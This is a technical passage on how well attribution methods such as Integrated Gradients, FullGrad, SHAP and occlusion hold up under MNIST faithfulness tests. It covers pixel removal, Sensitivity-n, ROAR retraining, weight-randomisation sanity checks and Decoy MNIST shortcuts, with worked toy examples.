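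Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, explain why Integrated Gradients may be weak at comparing two classes. On the path from a zero baseline to an 8, the network's probability for a 3 probably stays near zero, and so does its gradient. Subtracting the heatmap for 3 from the heatmap for 8 then changes it very little. They propose training a generative network to turn the input into a realistic image of the other class, and using that image as the baseline. The objection is strongest when attributing probabilities rather than logits, since the logit for 3 can change a lot while its probability stays small.

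Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, repeated the conversion from 8 to 3 with a different convolutional network to test their method, FullGrad. They prove that a ReLU network's output equals the sum of gradient × input over all pixels plus a contribution from every bias term. FullGrad starts with the gradient × input heatmap and adds a map for each convolutional layer showing where that layer's bias terms contributed. The standard version uses absolute values, and a variant keeps the signs.

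| Method | Average change in log-odds (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| FullGrad with signs | 12.93 ± 18.20 |
| Gradient | 11.92 ± 17.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.81 ± 20.11 |
| FullGrad | 8.26 ± 21.44 |
| Random pixels | 1.41 ± 8.21 |

Integrated Gradients came third of five, but the order of the top three is only weakly supported, because they differ by about a tenth of the spread. All four methods clearly beat random erasure. Srinivas and Fleuret attribute the weaker result of standard FullGrad to its use of absolute values, since this task requires separating evidence for an 8 from evidence against it.

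### Twenty pixels

Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with Occlusion-1, which removes each pixel on its own and uses the change in the score as its attribution. They used the same convolutional network with sigmoid activations, and the image of a 0 in which Integrated Gradients had highlighted the empty centre. They replaced pixels one after another with zero (mid-grey on their scale), from highest attribution to lowest, and recorded the network's output.

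For about the first 20 pixels, the output changed faster with Occlusion-1's ranking than with the ranking from Integrated Gradients. After that, it changed faster with Integrated Gradients. In a separate run that started with the pixels with the lowest attributions, the output rose, so the negative attributions marked evidence against the 0. These curves come from a single digit, and the crossover could come earlier or later for others.

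Ancona and colleagues explain the crossover by redundancy. If many pixels in the centre of the 0 do the same job, removing one of them changes little, but removing them together lowers the score. An invented network with three white pixels and a black baseline shows the effect:

F = 2 × (1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)) + 0.5 x₃.

Pixels 1 and 2 are redundant, because either one alone raises the first term to 2. Occlusion-1 attributes 0, 0 and 0.5 to the three pixels, and Integrated Gradients attributes 1, 1 and 0.5. The table shows how far the score falls from 2.5 as we remove pixels in each method's order.

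| Pixels removed | Occlusion-1 (order 3, 1, 2) | Integrated Gradients (order 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Occlusion-1 is ahead after one pixel, but Integrated Gradients overtakes it at two. Both rankings are valid because Occlusion-1 measures each pixel's effect alone, while Integrated Gradients divides the joint effect of redundant pixels among them.

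### Sensitivity-n

To test this on more than one digit, Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies it if the attributions of any n pixels add up to the change in the score when those pixels are removed. For MNIST, Sensitivity-784 is the same as completeness, so Integrated Gradients satisfies it. Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition.

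In the three-pixel example, Integrated Gradients fails for n = 1 because removing pixel 1 doesn't change the output, yet its attribution is 1. Occlusion-1 fails for n = 2 because removing pixels 1 and 2 together changes the output by 2, yet their attributions add up to 0.

Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. In a linear model, each pixel contributes its weight times its value, regardless of the other pixels. Every method in the study returns this product, so the attributions of any set of pixels sum to that set's contribution to the output.

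The proof continues with models that are not linear, where there must be two pixels whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Sensitivity-1 requires each pixel's attribution to equal its separate effect, and Sensitivity-2 requires the two attributions to add up to the joint effect, so they cannot both hold. For x₁ · x₂ with two white pixels, removing either pixel lowers the score by 1, so each attribution would have to be 1. But removing both also lowers the score by 1, so the two attributions would have to sum to 1.

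The second part is slightly too strong, because a model can be nonlinear without any interaction between pixels. In x₁² + x₂, for example, each pixel's effect doesn't depend on the other pixel. If the removal value equals the baseline, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1 both satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n on this model, though gradient × input does not. No method can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n when pixels interact, and a network that recognises strokes needs many such interactions.

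Since no method passes for every n, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes to passing. For each digit and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual change in the score. They averaged the correlations over about 1,000 digits and varied n from 1 to about 80% of the pixels. They tested a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each trained with four activation functions.

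| Activation | Accuracy, fully connected | Accuracy, convolutional | Finding specific to this activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 97.9% | 99.1% | Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same attributions as gradient × input |
| Tanh | 98.1% | 98.8% | In the fully connected network, gradient × input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods |
| Sigmoid | 98.1% | 98.6% | Layer-wise relevance propagation failed |
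| Softplus | 98.1% | 98.8% | Layer-wise relevance propagation failed |

Occlusion-1 was best at identifying the few most important pixels, but its correlation fell steadily in every experiment as n, the number of pixels in the set, grew. On simple networks, the correlation stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation for capturing the joint effect of many pixels. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave very similar results, so DeepLIFT, which is faster, is a good substitute in most networks. The paper plots the correlations without listing their values, which is enough to support these patterns but not an exact ranking for each activation function.

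### Removing the pixels that should not matter

Srinivas and Fleuret's other MNIST test blackens the pixels that a heatmap ranks lowest and measures the fractional change in the score of the most confident class. They chose these pixels because blackening the highest-ranked pixels of photographs had created artificial edges, and for several heatmap methods it had changed the output about as much as removing pixels at random. A good heatmap should also identify pixels that the network can do without.

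| Method | 50% of pixels removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 ± 0 | 0.004 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |
| FullGrad | 0.06 ± 0.13 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.55 ± 0.30 |
| FullGrad with signs | 0.19 ± 0.19 | 0.34 ± 0.23 | 0.63 ± 0.27 |
| Gradient | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.27 | 0.88 ± 0.34 |
| Random pixels | 0.82 ± 0.28 | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 1.12 ± 0.42 |

Lower numbers are better, so Integrated Gradients came first in every column. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that MNIST may suit the method because its pixels are almost all black or white and removed pixels become black.

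The perfect zero in the 50% column probably results from how the test works. Half of an MNIST image is 392 pixels, barely more than the black margin contains. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution. If the test ranks pixels by the size of their attributions, black pixels come last, and blackening them leaves the image unchanged. Ranking the pixels by brightness, without using the network, would also give a perfect zero.

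At 70%, the test removes 549 pixels, which still changes nothing in a digit with 235 or fewer inked pixels. Most digits must lose ink only in the 90% column, where 78 pixels remain. Integrated Gradients leads FullGrad by 0.11 in that column, about a third of the spread. This is some evidence that it ranks ink pixels well, but much weaker evidence than the first two columns suggest.

### What a zero means

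In *Null importance*, published in September 2026, Raskutti and colleagues ask what it means when each method gives a pixel a score of zero. They applied five methods to ten images of a handwritten 0 and a small pretrained ResNet. Three were saliency maps, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with ten steps. The other two were SHAP and MinSHAP. SHAP estimates Shapley values by revealing some of the digit's pixels and filling in the others from background images. MinSHAP takes the smallest change in the prediction from revealing a pixel, whereas SHAP takes the average.

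An invented score shows how much the methods can disagree about one pixel:

F = x₁ × (x₂ − 0.5).

Both pixels are white, and the baseline (for SHAP and MinSHAP, the background image) is black. Along the straight-line path, the gradient for pixel 1 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the negative and positive halves cancel.

| Method | What a zero for a pixel means | Value for pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A tiny change to the pixel would not affect the score | 0.5 |
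| Gradient × input | The same, or the pixel matches the baseline | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | The pixel matches the baseline, its gradient is zero along the path, or its gradients cancel | 0 |
| SHAP | Revealing the pixel never changes the score, or the changes cancel | 0 |
| MinSHAP | The smallest change from revealing the pixel is zero, though others may be positive | −0.5 |

Pixel 1 has an attribution of zero, but erasing it lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a zero from Integrated Gradients does not prove that a pixel had no influence along the path, because positive and negative gradients can cancel.

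Raskutti and colleagues compared the MNIST pictures by eye, without removing any pixels. The saliency and gradient × input maps were blank, as described earlier. They found that SHAP's pictures were diffuse and MinSHAP's showed a clearer pattern around the digit. SHAP and MinSHAP each took about an hour with the chosen settings, and the researchers think that using more combinations of pixels might sharpen both.

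The paper also shifts each heatmap to a mean of zero before drawing it, which makes the zeros hard to see. If the attributions had a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.005 (invented numbers), a black pixel with zero attribution would appear as −0.2, its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The comparison therefore shows how the methods' patterns differ on ten examples of one digit, but it does not rank the methods by faithfulness.

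### Images the network has never seen

Erasing pixels produces images unlike any in the training set, so the score may drop both because important pixels are gone and because the images are unfamiliar to the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) separates these effects by training a new network on the altered images. Performance fell far less with retraining than without it, which suggests that unfamiliar images cause much of the drop in ordinary removal tests.

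The size of this effect also depends on the type of network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) enlarged small colour photographs and masked random parts of them. A convolutional network changed its predictions after less masking than a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The same heatmap could therefore look more faithful on one network only because masking disrupts that network more.

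Black patches are probably less disruptive on MNIST than on photographs, since most of every digit image is already black and blacking out a pixel at the edge of a stroke only thins the stroke. Scattered black pixels inside a thick stroke are less natural. In the digit-conversion test, a method that removes a whole stroke may produce a realistic 3, while one that picks scattered pixels produces a damaged 8.

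### The removal value can choose the winner

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the value that replaces a removed pixel can determine which method performs best, even for a linear model. Suppose two pixels have weights of 1 and 3 and brightnesses of 1 and 0.2. Setting them to zero changes the score by 1 and 0.6, so pixel 1 should rank first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each instead changes the score by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so pixel 2 should rank first.

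For a linear model, the optimal attribution method provably depends on how pixels are removed. If they are set to zero, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal because they rank pixels by weight times brightness. If uniform noise is added instead, saliency maps and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image) are optimal because they rank pixels by weight alone.

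Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, removing the highest-ranked pixels first. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on what replaced the removed pixels. A related test, Insertion, starts with only the replacement and adds the highest-ranked pixels back. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from the network's training data. The replacements that erased the most information also produced the images least like that data. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each network that brings the activations just before the last layer to zero.

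They used photographs, but the problem is easy to reproduce on a digit. Ancona and colleagues painted the highlighted centre of the 0 grey in their test. Painting it black would have changed nothing, because those pixels were already black, and Integrated Gradients would have looked worse with the same heatmap and network.

Replacing pixels with black can't show whether gaps matter, and neither can integrated gradients with a black baseline. The empty top of an open 4 is already black, so blackening it changes nothing, which agrees with the heatmap's value of zero there. But ink in that gap could turn the 4 into a 9, so testing whether the gap matters requires adding ink.

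### Retraining after removal

The retraining test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* is called remove and retrain, or ROAR. It replaces the highest-ranked share of pixels in every image with the dataset's average value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy is supposed to mean that the removed pixels mattered more.

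Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but Srinivas and Fleuret object that the new network may use parts of the image that the original one ignored, so its accuracy does not explain the original network. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), the accuracy that the new network can reach depends on how much information the altered image still contains about its class. The positions of the removed pixels can be part of that information.

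MNIST is an extreme case of this leak. With a black baseline, the pixels with the largest attributions all lie on the strokes. The average MNIST pixel is dark grey, so replacing the stroke pixels with it would leave the digit visible in dark grey on black, and a new network could learn to classify it. Replacing them with black would avoid this, but it would give a good score to any method that ranks stroke pixels first, including a ranking by brightness.

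Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, raise another problem. If two images of different classes differ at two pixels, and either pixel is enough to tell them apart, a retrained network fails only after the test has removed both. Two heatmaps that rank the pixels in opposite orders therefore get the same result. GOAR subtracts the attributions from the image instead of removing whole pixels, uses a diffusion model (a generative network trained to remove noise) to make the result realistic again, and then retrains. It counts every image that the retrained networks misclassify at any strength of the change, because an image can become recognisable again if the change goes too far.

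Park and colleagues ran GOAR, a retraining test, on MNIST and other datasets, and compared methods including Integrated Gradients. But GOAR alters images differently from ROAR, so its results do not show how Integrated Gradients would fare when whole pixels are removed.

Integrated Gradients has done poorly on ROAR with small colour photographs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the accuracy of retrained networks did not drop until the test had removed 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. Methods with smoother heatmaps did better. Smoothing another method's heatmap also improved its result, which suggests that removing whole regions leads to better scores. When the removed pixels are scattered, a new network can recover the picture from neighbouring pixels, and the same could happen with the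 strokes of a digit.

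## Does the heatmap show what the network learned?

Another kind of test changes the network instead of removing pixels from the image. If erasing everything the network learned leaves the heatmap looking the same, the heatmap can't be evidence of what the network learned.

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this kind. The weight test randomises a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the output layer down to the first convolution, and computes a new heatmap after each layer. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest trained. The label test shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a 7 may be labelled 2, and trains a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can do this only by memorising images, and it does no better than guessing on new digits.

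Their MNIST network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters of size 5 × 5, max-pooling after each, and a dense layer of 1,024 units. It classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly before they randomised it. They drew the replacement weights from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, and using a uniform distribution instead led to the same conclusions.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the 784 attributions in each heatmap and measures how well the rankings agree, from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). They computed it once with signed attributions and once with absolute values. For photographs, they also used two measures of visual similarity, SSIM, which compares small patches of the images, and HOG, which compares the directions of edges. They left out SSIM and HOG for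 MNIST because they consider its images somewhat artificial.

Integrated Gradients gave contradictory results when the network's weights were randomised. The shape of the input was still visible and the absolute values still ranked the pixels in nearly the same order, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Saliency maps passed this weight test, while guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps hardly changed. In the label test, the signs in the Integrated Gradients heatmap of a 0 changed, but the heatmap still clearly showed a 0. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a picture for a legitimate explanation, and they found the effect particularly strong on images with a zero background, like MNIST.

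### Why the sign changes the verdict

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop version of this work, compared rankings of absolute values on 200 MNIST digits. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already replied to it in *A Note about* (2018), pointing out that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, all those pixels get zero in both heatmaps, and the shared zeros push the correlation towards 1.

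An invented image with ten pixels, two of them inked, shows how strong this effect is.

| | Pixel 1 (ink) | Pixel 2 (ink) | Pixels 3 to 10 (black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Random network | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The two networks' heatmaps have opposite signs at both inked pixels, and a different pixel has the larger absolute attribution in each. The rank correlation of the signed values is −1. With absolute values it is 0.975, because both heatmaps rank the eight black pixels last. On a full digit with 20% ink, the absolute-value correlation is about 0.98 even when the two heatmaps rank the inked pixels in unrelated orders.

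Sundararajan and Taly repeated the weight test on 50 random MNIST digits and varied only the comparison.

| What they compared | Rank correlation after randomising |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, inked pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The correlation of 0.4 between the trained and randomised networks' heatmaps on the inked pixels comes from the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ. A grey pixel at the edge of a stroke gets a small multiplier in both networks, so its attribution tends to be small in both. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the two products had a correlation of 0.424, about the same as the two heatmaps.

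The average signed correlation of zero is less impressive than it looks. Integrated Gradients is linear, so reversing the sign of every weight and bias in the output layer reverses the logit and all 784 attributions. A random draw of weights is as likely as the same draw with its signs reversed, and the two have opposite correlations with the trained heatmap. The signed correlation must therefore average zero over many draws, whatever the trained heatmap looks like. Gradient × input would pass for the same reason. The comparison of absolute values over all pixels could hardly have come out low. The comparison on inked pixels is the only one that Integrated Gradients could easily have either passed or failed, and it passed.

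Sundararajan and Taly also drew positive and negative attributions separately. As the weights became random, parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative, and whole strokes broke into pieces. The sum of the attributions shrank towards zero, as completeness requires when the logit shrinks, but this wasn't visible in the pictures because each had its own colour scale. Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the workshop paper had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy.

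### Should an untrained network give a different picture?

Both sides assume that a good heatmap should change when the network does. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that on MNIST the correct heatmap may be much the same for a trained network and a random one. The digit is the only thing in the picture, so a trained network should respond to it, and a random network may too. Even random convolutional layers can preserve information about the digit. The workshop paper cites earlier work in which a simple classifier, trained on the outputs of a random network's layers, misread only 2% of MNIST digits.

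Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the relevant part of the picture is known. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and each reached 99% test accuracy. Saliency maps and guided backpropagation both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test but passed this one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test's result depends on the task and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

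They didn't test Integrated Gradients, but we can use its formula to predict how it would do. With a black baseline, the added shape and the digit can both receive attributions because both contain ink, so we could use the heatmaps to tell the two networks apart. In another task, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. This task would be harder for Integrated Gradients because the evidence for a deletion is the empty bottom half, which is black and would get zero attribution.

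Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uninformative noise scores extremely well on the weight test, because two noisy pictures have almost nothing in common. A program that ignored the network and returned random numbers would pass. In their experiments with photographs, Integrated Gradients did better than guided backpropagation on the weight test but substantially worse on a test that replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred ones. They attribute part of this difference to noise in the gradients.

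Binder and colleagues also object that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. The lower layers still react to the same parts of the image, and strong reactions tend to remain strong. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of signals, one group at least ten times stronger than the other, and gets new random weights. By their formula, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. A faithful heatmap should therefore keep some of its old structure. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation has some effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

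Their point about the lower layers applies to digits, because an early filter that responds to a stroke still does so when the output layer is random. Their argument that skip connections carry signals around the randomised layers doesn't apply to a small network without such connections. On MNIST with a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ produces the digit's outline for almost any weights, so the outline's survival is almost no evidence for or against the network.

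### Heatmaps without the multiplication

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested how much the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ contributes to the heatmap. They trained an MNIST network on shuffled labels and drew Integrated Gradients maps with and without multiplying by this factor. The digit was still visible when they included the factor, but the maps looked random when they left it out. When they randomized the weights of a photograph classifier, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps from before and after was almost twice as high with the factor as without it. They recommend that users draw both versions.

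This is good advice, but Binder and colleagues' objection applies here, because a map without the factor may change more just because it is noisier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that random weights made the photograph classifier less smooth, so the integral became less accurate. Anyone who runs the test on digits should check the completeness gap for the randomised network too.

Recent papers still use the weight test, but they disagree about how to measure similarity.

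- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports one method whose maps, after randomisation of a photograph classifier's last three layers, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals and an SSIM of only about 0.5.
- *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out on purpose, citing Binder and colleagues, and uses the rank correlation of absolute values instead. On MNIST with a black baseline, that is the measure that the black pixels inflate.
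- In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which concerns medical images, Integrated Gradients changed more than the other methods, yet its maps kept a cosine similarity of 0.628 with the originals. Another method's maps kept 0.963, although the top tenth of their patches overlapped by only about as much as chance would give.
- With a fully randomised weather model, Integrated Gradients produced almost constant maps in the tests reported in *GeoXplain*.

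*GNN-VIEW* may have the most useful design for digits. It compares the trained and random models' heatmaps with each other and with the input. If the random network's heatmap resembles the digit as much as the trained network's does, the resemblance comes from the digit's outline. Sarpong and Commey add that a method can pass both the weight and label tests and still be useless for a given task.

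### A shortcut in the corner

Random networks show what a heatmap should not look like, but to check whether it finds the right pixels, researchers need a network for which they know what those pixels are. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) built one using Decoy MNIST, a version of MNIST with a grey patch of 4 × 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the patch has brightness 255 − 25y for digit y, so it reveals the digit. In the test images, its shade is random.

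The network was small and fully connected, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On ordinary MNIST, it reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% in testing. A developer who looked only at training accuracy would have preferred the network that learned the shortcut.

The patch can mislead a convolutional network too. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version with patches in all four corners, which lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. Feedback to ignore the patches, given on 189 training images, restored accuracy to within 1.7 percentage points of the original. The name "Decoy-MNIST" does not always refer to the same kind of image. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) uses it for images with a coloured area beside the digit, and its results differ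 from those on other versions.

Ross and colleagues examined their network with input gradients and with LIME, which alters regions of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Both methods highlighted the patch on a 7 that the network classified as a 3. Expected gradients, a method closely related to Integrated Gradients, also highlighted the patch in the similar dataset described earlier, where the corner's brightness is 255 × y/9.

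If a network used only the patch, no experiment would be necessary, because sensitivity (b) gives zero to pixels that don't affect the score, and completeness then assigns the whole change in the score to the 16 patch pixels. A real network uses the strokes as well as the patch, as the 55% test accuracy suggests, since guessing would give about 10%. Only a measurement can show how clearly the patch then stands out. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes a suitable one for photographs with planted patches, which involves correlating each heatmap with a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and including an edge detector for comparison.

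In Ross and colleagues' version, a 0 has a white patch, which passes through the shades for 9, 8, 7 and so on along the path from black. If the network distinguishes these shades precisely, the score for 0 rises only in the last tenth or so of the path. With ten steps, the approximation might include only one gradient from that stretch, so the result could be badly wrong, though the completeness gap would probably reveal the error.

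### When the patch has the baseline's colour

The patch is never black in Ross and colleagues' training images, but in the other version it is black for every 0.

| Digit | Patch brightness, 255 − 25y | Difference from black (0 to 1) | Patch brightness, 255 × y/9 | Difference from black (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.61 | 113 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 30 | 0.12 | 255 | 1.00 |

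An invented network that recognises a 0 only by its black patch shows what goes wrong. Let p be the brightness of the patch, treated as one pixel, and let the score for 0 be

F = ReLU(1 − 10p).

For a 0, p is 0 and the score is 1. A black baseline also has p = 0 and a score of 1, so there is no difference to attribute and the heatmap is blank, even though the network relies entirely on the patch. The baseline's score is a clue, because a network that recognised zeros by their strokes should not be certain that a blank image is a 0.

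Drawing baselines from the training set solves the problem here. If all ten digits are equally common, nine of every ten baselines have a patch value of at least 0.11 and therefore a score of 0. Those nine each give the patch an attribution of 1 and the tenth gives it 0, so the average is 0.9.

In the same network, the gradient can miss a shortcut that Integrated Gradients detects. For a 4, p is 0.44, where the score for 0 is flat, so the gradient of that score is zero. With a black baseline, the score falls from 1 to 0 along the path and the patch gets an attribution of −1, which correctly marks it as the reason the network rejects a 0. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) address a related weakness. They still use Decoy MNIST as a benchmark, but argue that suppressing the gradient only at the training images isn't enough, because it can be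 large a short distance away. Their method also suppresses the gradient at nearby values of the patch.

Comparing the heatmaps of two networks can't replace planting a shortcut and looking for it. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) treats similar Integrated Gradients maps, computed with a black baseline, as a sign that a network trained on images with shortcuts works like one trained without them. Implementation invariance guarantees only that networks computing the same function get the same maps. Networks that compute different functions can also share a heatmap, as the earlier example with two white pixels showed.

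### Can readers tell the difference?

These digit experiments did not test how people read the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues were relying on their own judgment of the pictures when they wrote that the heatmap of a network trained on random labels could fool an analyst. Ross and colleagues were doing the same when they wrote that gradient maps let users detect the corner patch. Sundararajan and Taly thought that signed colours made the difference between trained and random networks clear, but added that more work was needed on how viewers interpret it.

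Labarta and colleagues tested readers, who did little better than guessing, but they didn't use Integrated Gradients. They also asked readers about single predictions, which is a different task from spotting a shortcut. A study on Decoy MNIST could show people heatmaps from two networks, one trained with the patch and one without, and ask which network would fail on new digits. Someone guessing on 100 such pairs would get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so a score of 60 or more would be fairly good evidence that the heatmaps helped.
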